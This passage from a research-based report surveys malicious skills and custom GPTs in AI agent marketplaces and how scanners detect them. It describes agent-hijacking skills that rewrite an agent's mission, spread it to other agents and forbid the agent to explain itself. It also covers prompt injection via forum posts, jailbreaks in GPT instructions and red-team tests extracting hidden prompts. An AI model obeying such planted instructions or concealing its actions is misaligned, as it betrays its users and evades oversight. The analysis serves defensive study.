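The first counts were low partly because the attackers were still uploading. VirusTotal noted that the number of skills from hightower6eu was growing, and three days later Antiy attributed 677 to the account. Koi's second count came after Antiy's but was lower, probably because Koi scanned the marketplace itself, while Antiy searched the historical repository, which still held packages that ClawHub had taken down.

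Antiy attributed the 1,184 packages to twelve accounts, and the two largest published 90% of them. It's unclear how many people were behind these accounts. OpenSourceMalware linked two of the accounts because one's skills fetched files from the other's GitHub page, but Antiy says the relationships between accounts need more analysis. The total includes attacks that Koi treats as separate from ClawHavoc, such as the weather skill, so it counts all known malicious packages on ClawHub up to that date, most of them from one campaign.

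ClawHub's problem was unusually severe in those weeks. Koi's first count of malicious skills amounts to 12% of the marketplace, compared with the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues confirmed on two other registries in January. Differences in method explain some of the gap, but a few accounts can also quickly raise the share of malicious skills in a young marketplace by publishing hundreds of copies.

### Old tricks and new targets

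Most of the known cases use false prerequisites. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub for *MalSkillBench*, and found that 607 (86%) used this trick. Two accounts had published 569 of the 703. The researchers started with cases that security companies had already reported, then looked for other skills from the same accounts. This method favours large, well-publicised campaigns, so the 86% is not independent evidence of how common false prerequisites are among all malicious skills.

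Guo and colleagues argue that most of these attacks are familiar software fraud in a new setting. Criminals have long sent emails telling people to install an urgent update that is actually malware. Attackers make the same request in a skill's documentation by presenting malware as a prerequisite. Some also reused old code. The "math-calculator" skill, which gave an outsider control of the user's computer, contained the same code as a malicious package for Python programmers, apart from the address it contacted.

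Fraud is easier with agent skills than with ordinary software packages. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs it or loads it into a program. A malicious skill runs while the agent is working on a task the user requested, so stealing a password can look like logging in, and collecting files can look like gathering background information. The agent may also carry out the false setup itself, without a person who might hesitate. Attackers also need less technical expertise. Liu and colleagues compare making a malicious skill to writing a phishing email, because plain language is enough.

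Guo and colleagues consider only 12 skills, or 1.7% of their collection, to be of a new kind. These targeted the agent instead of the computer it runs on. One arranged for outside code to run at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose so that it would serve a particular person, collect other agents' instructions and spread the same mission to them. A third began its instructions with a mandatory policy that limited the agent to a fixed reply and forbade it to explain what it was doing.

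Liu and colleagues classed a larger share of the malicious skills they studied, 10%, as agent hijackers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The studies used different definitions and marketplaces, and one or two accounts published most of the skills in each collection. Both figures may also be too low, because an antivirus company that identifies a password stealer can search for the same program elsewhere, but the email skill contained no such program.

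On this evidence, most of the documented abuse is ordinary fraud, and the new kind is rare but harder to find. A marketplace can catch many false prerequisites by looking for skills that require an unknown download. But to catch the email skill, it would have to recognize that an email tool has no good reason to copy every message to a stranger.

### After ClawHavoc

Attackers kept using the false prerequisite after security companies had exposed it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, when the marketplace was already scanning skills. It found five harmful skills still available. Two of them, published on May 17, posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a site for analysing financial markets. They followed the ClawHavoc pattern closely but used a new server and a different password stealer.

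Two of the other skills relied on the agent to make money. One, "money-radar", offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the developer's website and use its referral links, which identified the developer as the source of the customer. The developer could change the list at any time. A user who asked for a good bank account might think the agent had compared the options, when the developer had chosen which products to promote.

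The other skill, "letssendit", had agents send cryptocurrency to a wallet that its operator controlled, supposedly to launch a new token together. According to Unit 42, the operator bought tokens at the lowest price before the agents received any. The operator could then profit by selling to outside investors who mistook the agents' coordinated buying for real demand.

Both techniques adapt old schemes, although Unit 42 describes them as novel. Advisers have long hidden their commissions, and speculators have long talked up worthless assets. With an agent, the developer doesn't have to persuade each user separately, because the agent can recommend the product or spend the money itself.

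Reports of malicious skills continued through the second half of 2026. In July, the security company ESET identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious agent toolsets, according to Palmer's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026). A campaign that month involved skills with 1.7 million recorded installations, though TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that the attackers added the harmful code only later.

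Another campaign, TrojanPony, also began in July and was still active in late November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises an investigation by the company AIR Security. The attacker copied popular skills for programmers and offered the copies as improved versions. Installing or using a copy ran a program that put MopsStealer, which steals passwords, on Windows computers.

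On November 26, AIR Security counted 487 public GitHub repositories that still contained the malicious files, although the original account was gone. Of these, 413 were forks, which are users' copies of other people's projects. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had added the files using a stolen access token. The total shows how far the files had spread, not how many separate attacks or victims there were. A stolen credential can also harm people other than its owner, because an attacker can use it to publish malware under a developer's name that they already trust.

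At least one of the malicious skills was still easy to find. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that it remained listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

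## Assistants that openly offer prohibited services

Some developers openly advertise services that the marketplace forbids, and people choose their listings because they want those services. This may harm an institution, such as a university that grades a chatbot's essay as a student's work. It can also harm the users themselves, as when a betting assistant encourages someone to gamble.

Most evidence on these listings concerns custom GPTs, because research on agent skills has focused on hidden harm. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a collection of risky skills for testing agents, for example, leaves out any skill whose stated task is already abusive.

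### A census of the GPT Store

Shen and colleagues searched the 755,297 GPTs they collected in 2024 for any whose name, description or sample questions showed that it broke OpenAI's rules. An OpenAI model scored the listings for risk, and two researchers read the 3,166 that scored highest. The team counted only the 2,051 that both researchers considered violations. These came from 1,634 developers and made up about 0.27% of the collection.

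| Category | GPTs | Developers | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | 560 | Any use of the service for illegal activity |
| Fraud | 544 | 396 | Scams, spam, fake reviews, plagiarism, academic dishonesty |
| Economic harm | 338 | 297 | Gambling, payday loans, multi-level marketing |
| Pornography | 174 | 159 | Sexual content and erotic chat |
| Physical harm | 156 | 128 | Weapons, warfare, self-harm |
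| Malware | 148 | 137 | Code meant to damage or break into computers |
| Hate speech | 123 | 119 | Hateful, harassing or violent content |
| Privacy violation | 50 | 47 | Tracking people or collecting their data without consent |
| Political lobbying | 26 | 26 | Mass-produced or targeted campaign material |
| Government decisions | 8 | 8 | High-risk uses in policing, migration and asylum |

The rows add up to more than 2,051 because some GPTs fell into several categories. Shen and colleagues also looked for GPTs involving child sexual abuse material and found none.

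OpenAI's rules prohibit much more than crime, so the GPTs in the census vary widely in how much harm they could do. The census counts an assistant that picks football bets the same as one that writes malware, and many of the GPTs in its economic harm category offered help with sports betting, which is legal in many places.

The census probably understates the number of violations, because Shen and colleagues left out every GPT on which the two researchers disagreed. They examined 120 of these GPTs. Forty had an innocent purpose but were easy to misuse, such as a cybersecurity assistant with "generate malware" among its sample questions. Another 38 had alarming names, such as "Poison Maker", but harmless sample questions. Most of the rest were named after real or fictional criminals, which could be either entertainment or an invitation to misuse.

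Many GPTs in the fraud category promised to reword AI-written text so that the detection software used by schools, publishers and websites would classify it as human writing. A student could then hand in a chatbot's essay, or a spammer could fill a website with automated articles. Shen and colleagues counted this as fraud because their definition includes plagiarism and academic dishonesty. Some users may have had a better reason, such as a detector that had wrongly flagged their own writing.

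One of these GPTs was the text-disguising assistant with 300,000 interactions mentioned earlier. The fraud category averaged 578 interactions per GPT, the highest of the ten categories, which implies a total of about 314,000. The other 543 GPTs in the category averaged fewer than 30 each. The text-disguising assistant also accounts for about 40% of all interactions with the 2,051 GPTs. Most developers who advertised a prohibited service therefore attracted few users, and a marketplace could have prevented much of the use by finding one listing.

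Of the 1,634 developers, 1,509 (92.35%) made only one such GPT. The other 125 made 542, often within a short time and for a single purpose. The most prolific published 97 GPTs in four hours on January 11, 2024, the day after the store opened, all meant to get past AI detectors. If all 97 fell into the fraud category, this developer supplied 18% of it. Shen and colleagues treated each account as a separate developer, so they may have counted someone with several accounts more than once.

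About 49% of these developers' GPTs were in the store's "Other" category or had no category, compared with 42% of ordinary GPTs. Shen and colleagues think the developers preferred not to disclose their purpose, but the difference is weak evidence of that because the same listings stated the purpose in their names, descriptions or sample questions.

### Whether the assistants delivered

A developer can advertise a prohibited service that ChatGPT then refuses to provide. To find out how often this happened, Shen and colleagues built a browser extension that opened the GPTs and sent them their own sample questions. Of the 2,051 GPTs, 1,314 had sample questions, and the extension ran 4,579 conversations with them. It also recorded the normally hidden messages between ChatGPT and any tools it called.

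The researchers used software based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each response answered the question. They also had GPT-4 rate each response's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The questions were suggestions the developers had written for their listings, so the test shows roughly what users would have received by clicking on them.

About 80% of the GPTs held at least one conversation without using any tools. In these conversations, malware GPTs answered 84% of the questions, illegal activity GPTs 77%, fraud GPTs 59%, and hate speech GPTs 46%. ChatGPT's safeguards evidently still blocked some of what the developers had advertised.

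An answer doesn't prove that the service worked. If a user asks a GPT to make an essay undetectable and it returns a reworded essay, that counts as an answer even if a detector would immediately flag the text as AI-generated. People who use openly dishonest services may therefore not get what they were promised.

GPTs that used ChatGPT's built-in tools, such as web search, answered more often in eight of the nine categories that allow a comparison. The biggest increase was in economic harm, from 77% to 92%. The group that used built-in tools included 373 GPTs and 1,160 conversations, so this comparison is fairly well supported.

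Shen and colleagues put more emphasis on outside services, which can supply material that ChatGPT would not write itself. One GPT, for example, fetched adult content from a Japanese website and displayed it in the chat. Among illegal activity GPTs, those that used an outside service answered every question, nearly 23 percentage points more than those without tools. The results in other categories were mixed:

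| Category | No tools | Built-in tools | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 77% | 82% | 100% |
| Pornography | 78% | 79% | 100% |
| Fraud | 59% | 72% | 67% |
| Economic harm | 77% | 92% | 64% |

The figures for outside services in fraud and economic harm were low mainly because connections failed. One GPT, for instance, could not reach the text-disguising service it depended on.

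The figures for outside services are too uncertain to support a general conclusion. Only 22 GPTs used outside services alone, in 49 conversations across at least four categories, so a few more failed connections could have changed the percentages considerably. The researchers also compared different GPTs answering different questions, rather than the same GPT with and without its outside service, which would have shown more directly whether the service made the difference. GPTs using outside services answered every question about illegal activity, but their average harm score was slightly lower than that of GPTs without tools, at 3.07 compared with 3.32.

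A developer can also weaken ChatGPT's safeguards with instructions alone. One GPT in the census had a sample question about crossing borders without legal permission, and answered it despite OpenAI's safeguards. Shen and colleagues extracted its instructions and found a jailbreak, a text written to make an AI model ignore its rules. To learn how often customisation makes a difference, researchers need to ask ChatGPT the same questions without customisation.

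### Direct requests to 782 GPTs

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues made that comparison in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025). They first tested whether custom GPTs would break OpenAI's rules when a user plainly asked them to, even if the listing advertised nothing prohibited.

The researchers chose three subjects on which OpenAI had specific rules: romantic companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", which returned 821 GPTs, and tested 782 of them. Most of the others had no description or failed because of technical errors.

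The researchers used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to write requests suited to each GPT's title and description. A cybersecurity GPT might receive a request for a tool to monitor someone's online activity without their consent. Each GPT received five direct requests. The researchers had also tried requests disguised as fiction or role-play, but the three people who labelled the answers agreed little more often than chance on whether the answers broke the rules.

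GPT-4o then judged whether each answer broke the relevant rule. OpenAI's wording of the rules was very short, so Rodriguez and colleagues gave the model a longer version with definitions and examples, drawing on university policies for academic dishonesty. They classified a GPT as non-compliant if at least one of its five answers broke the rules.

To check the judge, they compared its decisions with a researcher's labels for 40 pairs of requests and answers. The judge achieved an F1 score of 0.975. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a single number between 0 and 1:

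F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high. The scanner in the earlier example, with a recall of 90% and a precision of about 15%, would have an F1 score of only 0.26, although the ordinary average of the two figures is about 0.53. Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the F1 score separately for violating and acceptable answers, then averaged the two scores, weighting each by the number of answers of that type.

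The judge's accuracy was also 97.5%, meaning it disagreed with the researcher on one of 40 pairs. This is a good result, but the test was small, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from almost zero to about 13%.

Small errors also matter more when one bad answer is enough to fail a GPT. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, and these errors were independent, about 12% of GPTs that gave five acceptable answers would still fail. The judge must have done better than that on cybersecurity, where it failed only 7.4% of GPTs in total.

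Across all three subjects, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) gave at least one answer that the judge considered a violation. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs and about two-thirds for academic ones. A GPT's popularity, measured by its number of recorded chats, was only very weakly related to whether it passed.

The failures differed by subject. Romantic GPTs often acted as affectionate partners, as their listings suggested, and some also promoted similar chatbots on other sites. One of the most widely used academic GPTs advertised only help with searching and summarising documents, but wrote a complete university essay when asked.

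A cybersecurity GPT's answer depended on how the researchers described the task. It helped with a monitoring tool for network administrators but refused when the request made clear that the people being monitored had not consented. It also helped with a request that didn't mention consent and could have come from either a network administrator or a stalker.

### Violations that come from the underlying model

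Rodriguez and colleagues then sent the same requests to ChatGPT itself, running GPT-4 and GPT-4o without a developer's instructions. They could repeat 688 of the 782 sets of five requests. The results for GPT-4 were as follows:

| | GPT-4 broke the rules | GPT-4 followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke the rules | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT followed the rules | 14 | 292 |

The custom GPT and GPT-4 received the same verdict on 93% of the sets. Custom GPTs broke the rules on 382 sets (56%), GPT-4 on 362 (53%) and GPT-4o on 364. Most users who got a prohibited answer from a custom GPT could therefore have got one from ChatGPT by asking the same questions.

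A developer's influence is most likely to be found in the 34 sets where only the custom GPT broke the rules, but some of these may be due to chance. A model can answer the same question differently when asked again, and GPT-4 did worse than the custom GPT on 14 sets. Jailbreaks like the one in the border-crossing GPT can matter a great deal in a single case, but they can't explain most of the violations in this sample.

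The comparison understates what some developers added because a brief reply that plays along with a romantic request and sustained role-play as someone's girlfriend both count as violations. Rodriguez and colleagues found that several romantic GPTs were much more affectionate than the underlying models, adopted explicit romantic personas or included links to other companies' chatbots. They attribute these differences to deliberate choices by the developers.

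Applying the romance rule to ChatGPT is also problematic. Bai (2024) explains in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* that the January 2024 rules banned GPTs "aimed at" romantic companionship. That rule concerns a product's purpose. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so playing along with one request doesn't make it a prohibited companion, even if its answer fails the test.

### What the 58.7% figure means

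The 58.7% figure is the share of 782 selected GPTs that violated OpenAI's policies, but some reports have misread it. The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, applies it to custom ChatGPT assistants as a whole. The Argentine newspaper La Capital, in *Un estudio detectó que más de la mitad de los ChatGPT personalizados* (2026), reported that custom GPTs break the rules more than half the time. But a GPT that gave one prohibited answer and four acceptable ones counted as a violator, so the share of prohibited answers could be much lower.

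Rodriguez and colleagues found GPTs by searching for words connected with three subjects where they expected trouble, rather than choosing at random. The overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many GPTs came from each subject. If 80% of the sample had been cybersecurity GPTs and the rest split evenly between the other two subjects, the same failure rates within each subject would have given an overall rate of about 22%. The study does not estimate the rate for the many other GPTs in the store, such as recipe assistants and logo makers.

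The 0.27% that Shen and colleagues found is compatible with the 58.7% because the two studies counted different things. Shen and colleagues searched a large part of the store for listings that openly advertised something prohibited. Rodriguez and colleagues took a small, selected group of assistants and counted those that would do something prohibited on request. The document assistant that wrote an essay would count only in the second study, because its listing advertised nothing prohibited. A hate speech GPT could be counted in the first study even if it refused every request.

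Both figures also depend on the rules in force at the time. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, still ban academic dishonesty, fraud, real-money gambling and political campaigning. They no longer mention romantic companionship, the subject with the 98% failure rate. Anyone repeating the test under the new policies could not assume that an affectionate answer was a violation.

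The 58.7% figure comes from testing what GPTs would do when someone asked for prohibited help, so it does not measure the share of developers who are malicious. In most cases the underlying model would have given the same help. The developer of the document assistant may never have thought about essays. The same caution applies to *Unsafe by design*, which tested 14,904 custom GPTs for weaknesses, including whether they could be made to produce phishing content. A GPT that writes a phishing email for a determined user is open to misuse, but its developer may have done nothing to encourage it.

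What a developer wrote or added is better evidence of their purpose. Examples include a description that promises undetectable essays, a jailbreak in the instructions or a link to a paid companion service. Even this evidence can show only that the developer meant to offer something prohibited. Someone who publishes a romantic companion may break the marketplace's rules while giving users exactly what the listing promises.

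## Harm from careless developers

Developers can also mislead people or put them at risk without meaning to. Publishing an assistant or a skill requires no training in security or data protection, and a developer may never notice a mistake. The harm can come from an inaccurate privacy policy, needless data collection, an exposed password, or an abandoned project that someone else can take over.

### Privacy policies that don't match the data

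OpenAI required a privacy policy for every public action that connected a custom GPT to an outside service. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) checked whether those policies were accurate. They studied 5,286 GPTs with actions, using listings collected by April 2024.

Every action has a specification that lists the fields ChatGPT should fill in and send, such as "email" or "location". The researchers extracted 44,102 fields, labelled 775 by hand, and used those to train a small language model to recognise personal information in the rest. They then used other software to identify the types of data each policy disclosed, so that they could compare the two lists. This method shows what data a service could receive, but not what the service kept or did with it.

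The researchers called a policy complete if it listed every type of personal data the GPT could send, partial if it listed only some types or was vague, and broken if it was missing, was unreachable or mentioned none of the relevant data. Of the GPTs, 792 (15%) had complete policies, 2,258 (43%) had partial ones and 2,004 (38%) had broken ones. The software couldn't process the other 232 because their policies weren't in English.

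Even the 15% figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of the 792 GPTs with complete policies sent no personal data and so had nothing to disclose. The other 39 sent personal data and disclosed all of it.

Some of the partial policies may have been reasonable. Carrillo and colleagues gave the "partial" label to GPTs that relied on a parent company's general policy, and their software matched policy wording to the right type of data only about 88% of the time. But they could obtain usable policy text for only 3,400 of the GPTs, so many of the failures did not depend on fine distinctions in wording.

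Many developers seem to have treated the privacy policy as a formality. The researchers found 559 links to two websites that generate generic policies, and 388 links to Google. In another 142 instances, developers linked to legislation on a Canadian government website instead of a policy. A deceptive developer would have had little reason to do this, which suggests carelessness. Hou and colleagues also found 20 different privacy policies attached to actions with the same title, "Get weather data".

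Some developers also misunderstood how actions work. One asked ChatGPT to send the user's original request but replace sensitive details, such as names, with asterisks, apparently believing that this would protect users. Carrillo and colleagues tested this by setting up a service with the same kind of field and typing in personal information. The service received the entire message unredacted. A developer who trusted the asterisks could therefore have falsely promised users, in good faith, that their names would never leave ChatGPT.

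### Excessive data collection

A service can collect more than it needs even if its policy is accurate. Carrillo and colleagues found that about 35% of the fields they examined could carry personal data, which they defined broadly. A third of those fields held web addresses or languages, which are often harmless, but 779 fields were for passwords and 654 were for email addresses.

The most common type of personal data was the conversation. The researchers found 1,831 GPTs with fields that could capture whatever the user typed, and only about 0.5% of these GPTs disclosed it. Asking for the whole message is convenient because the developer doesn't have to work out which details the service needs. A tax helper might need only a user's income and marital status, but the message could also include the reasons for the user's divorce.

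ChatGPT's behaviour makes careless design worse. In a test based on a GPT for writing CVs, it tried to fill every field with information from the user's message, and left a field blank only if it found nothing suitable. A developer who lists unnecessary fields will therefore tend to receive unnecessary data. One GPT for hiring and job searches requested ten types of personal information, including salary, and a medical assistant requested eleven. In a separate test, ChatGPT sent only the location that the user had typed and did not add one from the user's internet connection, so the data the service received depended on the developer's fields and the user's words.

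Hou and colleagues similarly compared data collection with privacy policies in 2024. They concluded that 1,688 actions, or 29%, collected too much sensitive data, and that 1,366 assistants collected sensitive personal information contrary to their stated policies.

These counts don't show anyone's motive. The ten actions that collected the most types of undisclosed data included one that used the US National Park Service's website and another that used PubMed, a database of medical research. Neither is a likely front for stealing data, but the people who connected assistants to them may have had no link to either organisation. Some of these cases may not be over-collection at all. The types of data flagged for the park service included photos, videos and coordinates, which a parks website could be supplying to users instead of collecting from them. An action's specification describes both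 what the service receives and what it sends back, so software could confuse the two.

### Exposed passwords and keys

A carelessly written skill can expose its developer's credentials or its users'. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of leak in a random sample of 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the skills' text and code for warning signs, ran 3,156 of them in a sandbox with fake credentials, and had three researchers review the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. They attributed 437 of these to negligence and 83 to malice.

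The most common mistake was leaving in code used for testing. Programmers often print values on the screen, including passwords and access keys, to check that a program works. An agent reads whatever a skill's script prints, so a printed key becomes part of the agent's conversation. Someone can then get the key by asking for it, or by hiding a request in a web page that the agent reads. Of the 437 negligent skills, 352 exposed information through this or similar output. Separately, 237 of the 437 behaved normally until the researchers planted malicious text in the material the skills were processing, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests would probably not have noticed a problem.

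Developers wrote credentials directly into the files of 107 skills, some of which also printed credentials. This mainly endangers the developer, who may have to pay when a stranger uses the credentials, but it can also endanger users if the credentials give access to a database that holds their information. In 72% of these cases, the project's history mentioned an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that such assistants are spreading bad habits. But they don't report how often developers of other skills used these assistants, so the figure can't show that AI made the mistake more likely.

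Holzbauer and colleagues counted only credentials that they had confirmed still worked, which may explain why they found just 12 in a collection 14 times as large as the one that contained the 107 skills.

Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and the 100 most used on skills.sh. They flagged unsafe handling of credentials in 7.1% of the ClawHub skills and 5% of the skills.sh skills. These rates are higher than the 3.1% on SkillsMP partly because the scanner flagged risky instructions, such as telling an agent to put a password in a command, without requiring evidence of a leak. They also found secrets written into 34 ClawHub skills.

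Beurer-Kellner and colleagues stress that these warnings indicate exposure to risk, not malicious intent. The scanner also raised the credential-handling warning for 63% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious, so a marketplace can't use the warning alone to distinguish careless developers from malicious ones.

### Abandoned projects

A skill can become dangerous after its developer has stopped working on it. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over a trusted project can send malicious files to existing users as a routine update, without having to persuade anyone to install something new.

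Listings on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory point to GitHub addresses that contain the owner's username. If the owner changes that username, someone else may be able to register the old one and publish different files at the address the listing still points to. GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular projects' names, but many skills are not popular enough to qualify.

Holzbauer and colleagues looked for skills at risk by registering abandoned usernames and checking whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository names, without creating the repositories. They kept the usernames so that attackers couldn't claim them. Of the seven repositories open to takeover, five supplied 77 skills listed on skills.sh and two supplied 44 on SkillsDirectory.

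The skills.sh listings had a median of 25 downloads, but the most popular had 2,032. The researchers had to register accounts by hand and checked only repositories with at least five GitHub stars, so they probably missed some.

Suppose a developer keeps an honest tax helper in a GitHub repository, and 2,000 people install it through skills.sh. The developer later changes their username and loses interest in the project. GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so the listing still works and nobody thinks to update the address.

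Months later, an outsider registers the old username and creates a repository with the old name. GitHub stops forwarding visitors, so the listing now leads to the outsider's files. These are identical to the tax helper except for an added instruction for the agent to send the user's tax documents to the outsider. New users see a familiar name and 2,000 installations, and existing users may receive the altered version when they next update. The skills.sh review might catch the new instruction, but perhaps too late to protect the first person who installs the altered version.

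Moderators who investigated the original developer would find an honest person with a clean record, and banning that person would achieve nothing. The marketplace would need to correct the address or distribute its own copy of the files, as ClawHub does. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that both affected marketplaces distribute their own copies.

An outsider can also register a package name that never belonged to anyone. Li and colleagues describe skills with AI-generated instructions to run software packages that didn't exist. Attackers registered the invented names, so an agent that followed the instructions could have run whatever the attackers published under them.

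### Vulnerable does not mean malicious

Many skills from honest developers are risky because they bring in outside content, such as web pages and forum posts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills and 9% of the top 100 on skills.sh did this. An attacker can hide instructions in a forum post, and an agent that reads the post may follow them even if the skill works exactly as its developer intended.

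Some skills let a single website change the instructions that agents follow. A skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, instructed agents to check the site every few hours and download any new version of the skill's instructions. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the site's operator could have used this to take control of the agents of 1.5 million users. They don't report that the operator did so.

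For custom GPTs, the largest figure comes from *Unsafe by design*, which reported that over 95% of 14,904 GPTs lacked adequate protection. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, describe the same study in detail. They sent each GPT they tested the same seven kinds of request and recorded whether it complied:

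| What the researchers tried to obtain | GPTs that complied |
|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, requested through role-play | 96.5% |
| The GPT's own hidden instructions | 92.9% |
| A phishing email | 91.2% |
| A personalised message to trick someone into revealing a password | 80.1% |
| Malicious code, requested through fiction | 69.5% |
| Prohibited information, requested indirectly | 51.4% |
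| A persona that ignores all rules | 6.0% |

The researchers' totals for each category imply that they tested about 4,650 GPTs, far fewer than 14,904. They took only 200 from each of two categories, "Other" and uncategorised, which together held most of the sample.

They also don't say exactly what counts as adequate protection. In the remaining seven categories, 0.47% of GPTs complied with none of the requests, 1.29% with one, 31.36% with six, and 2.47% with all seven.

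The researchers deliberately tried to make the GPT misbehave in every test, so the results don't show how it treats ordinary users. Revealing hidden instructions mainly harms the developer, because a competitor can then copy their work.

Ogundoyin and colleagues sent the same requests to eight of OpenAI's own models. Each model complied with at least one request, but none wrote the phishing email. The researchers conclude that customisation tends to weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. Rodriguez and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference between custom GPTs and GPT-4. It remains unclear how much customisation matters, because the two studies used different requests and Ogundoyin and colleagues give only one yes-or-no result for each model and request.

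Ogundoyin and colleagues use "exploitable" and "malicious" interchangeably because an attacker can misuse either kind of GPT. That may be reasonable when estimating how many GPTs could help an attacker, but it is a poor basis for judging developers because it groups someone who forgot to add a safeguard with someone who built a tool for fraud.

### Repair or exclusion

A careless developer usually has good reason to fix a mistake, especially one that exposes their own password. Chen and colleagues reported all 520 leaking skills to SkillsMP, which began to act within 48 hours. The marketplace permanently removed the 83 malicious skills. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of credentials written into files, which suggests that many careless developers will respond to a warning. The researchers give no fix rate for the much larger number of skills that printed credentials. Developers may find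 those leaks less alarming when the credentials belong to users.

A developer who exposes a key in a skill needs to cancel it and create a new one, because editing the skill does not remove the key from existing copies. Chen and colleagues found that credentials which developers had deleted from their own projects survived in more than 50 copies made by other people. If a marketplace removed the listing without explaining why, the developer might never replace the key, and the old one would keep working for anyone who had a copy. Users also need a warning if the skill may have exposed their own keys.

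Warning a deceptive developer is the wrong response, because the developer learns what to hide better and has time to keep stealing. Excluding the developer at least stops new users from getting the skill through that listing. The marketplace sometimes needs to block an honest developer's listing at once too, such as when an outsider has taken over the tax helper, but it can restore the listing once it is safe.

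Choosing between these responses is hard because carelessness and malice can have the same visible effect. In the sandbox, 91 skills leaked credentials both in normal use and under attack. After reading the skills' code and documentation, Chen and colleagues classified 72 as malicious and 19 as careless.

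## How scanners judge listings and how often they err

AI marketplaces list far more products than people could review, so software does most of the checking. Holzbauer and colleagues report that in early 2026 ClawHub combined VirusTotal with its own AI scanner, skills.sh used scanners from several outside companies, and SkillsDirectory relied on more than 50 fixed rules. A full review can also include a trial run and a human decision. Marketplaces usually run quick tests on every listing first and save slower ones for listings that already look suspicious.

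### The stages of a review

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that would be hard for any single test to catch. It is advertised as a fix for remote access problems. Its instructions tell the agent to gather a bundle of diagnostic files, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads everything to an outside server. The instructions, settings file and script each look like ordinary troubleshooting, and the theft becomes clear only when someone reads all three together.

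A review of this skill might start with fixed rules, which search for text or code from earlier attacks. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that two rule-based scanners took only 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per skill. A rule might detect that one file mentions stored credentials and another sends data out, but many legitimate tools do both. Rules also tend to miss attacks that use unfamiliar code or ordinary prose.

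Rule-based scanners raise many false alarms because they ignore context. Liu and colleagues found that one from Cisco had flagged made-up passwords in test files, routine commands that clear temporary files, and a harmless Python function that shares its name with a riskier one. Even if the scanner had caught every malicious skill in their collection, at most 1.1% of its flags would have been correct.

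The next stage compares files and links with databases of known malware and dangerous websites. A match is fairly strong evidence, but the database must already contain the file or address. The remote-access skill would pass if nobody had reported its server. Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal on the 703 malicious skills they had collected from ClawHub. It caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 they classed as credential theft.

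An AI model can read the description, instructions and code together and judge whether the skill's actions fit its purpose. It has the best chance of connecting the three files, but it can also mistake an honest installation step for an attack. The developer writes the text that the model reads, and can include an innocent explanation or instructions aimed at the scanner. Results also depend on the model used. Wang and colleagues ran their own system with five models on 100 malicious and 100 honest skills. It caught 95 malicious skills and flagged 24 honest ones with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but caught 70 and flagged 14 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

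Running a suspicious skill in a sandbox can produce evidence that it is malicious. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, tested skills with ordinary requests and with requests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and recorded what the agent did. They called a skill malicious only if the log contained a specific harmful act. Nearly all the confirmed attacks used tools that could write files, run programs or install further skills. Almost none used read-only tools, although the agent used those tools often.

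If the sandbox contained fake cloud credentials, the remote-access skill would probably upload them, which would expose it. Other skills would go undetected because they wait for a particular date, computer or later session. Attacks written in plain language are also harder to observe, since they work only if the agent follows them. Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills for a test collection and kept those whose attacks left evidence in a trial run. They kept 94.5% of the skills with malicious code but 75.8% of those that relied on written instructions. The figure fell to 62.5% when the instructions were hidden, for example in invisible characters.

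Hossain and colleagues ran a skill in the sandbox only if both their AI model and a marketplace scanner had flagged it, so the sandbox couldn't catch malicious skills that either had passed as safe. Misses accumulate in any such sequence. If three stages each flag 90% of the malicious skills they receive, only 73% are flagged by all three.

Scanning in stages leaves far fewer listings for human reviewers to check. When Liu and colleagues narrowed 98,380 skills this way, about 4% of those flagged by the first stage turned out to be malicious, compared with 21% of the 762 that reached the two reviewers. People still disagree about what they see, so they make mistakes even at this last stage.

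### Choosing a threshold

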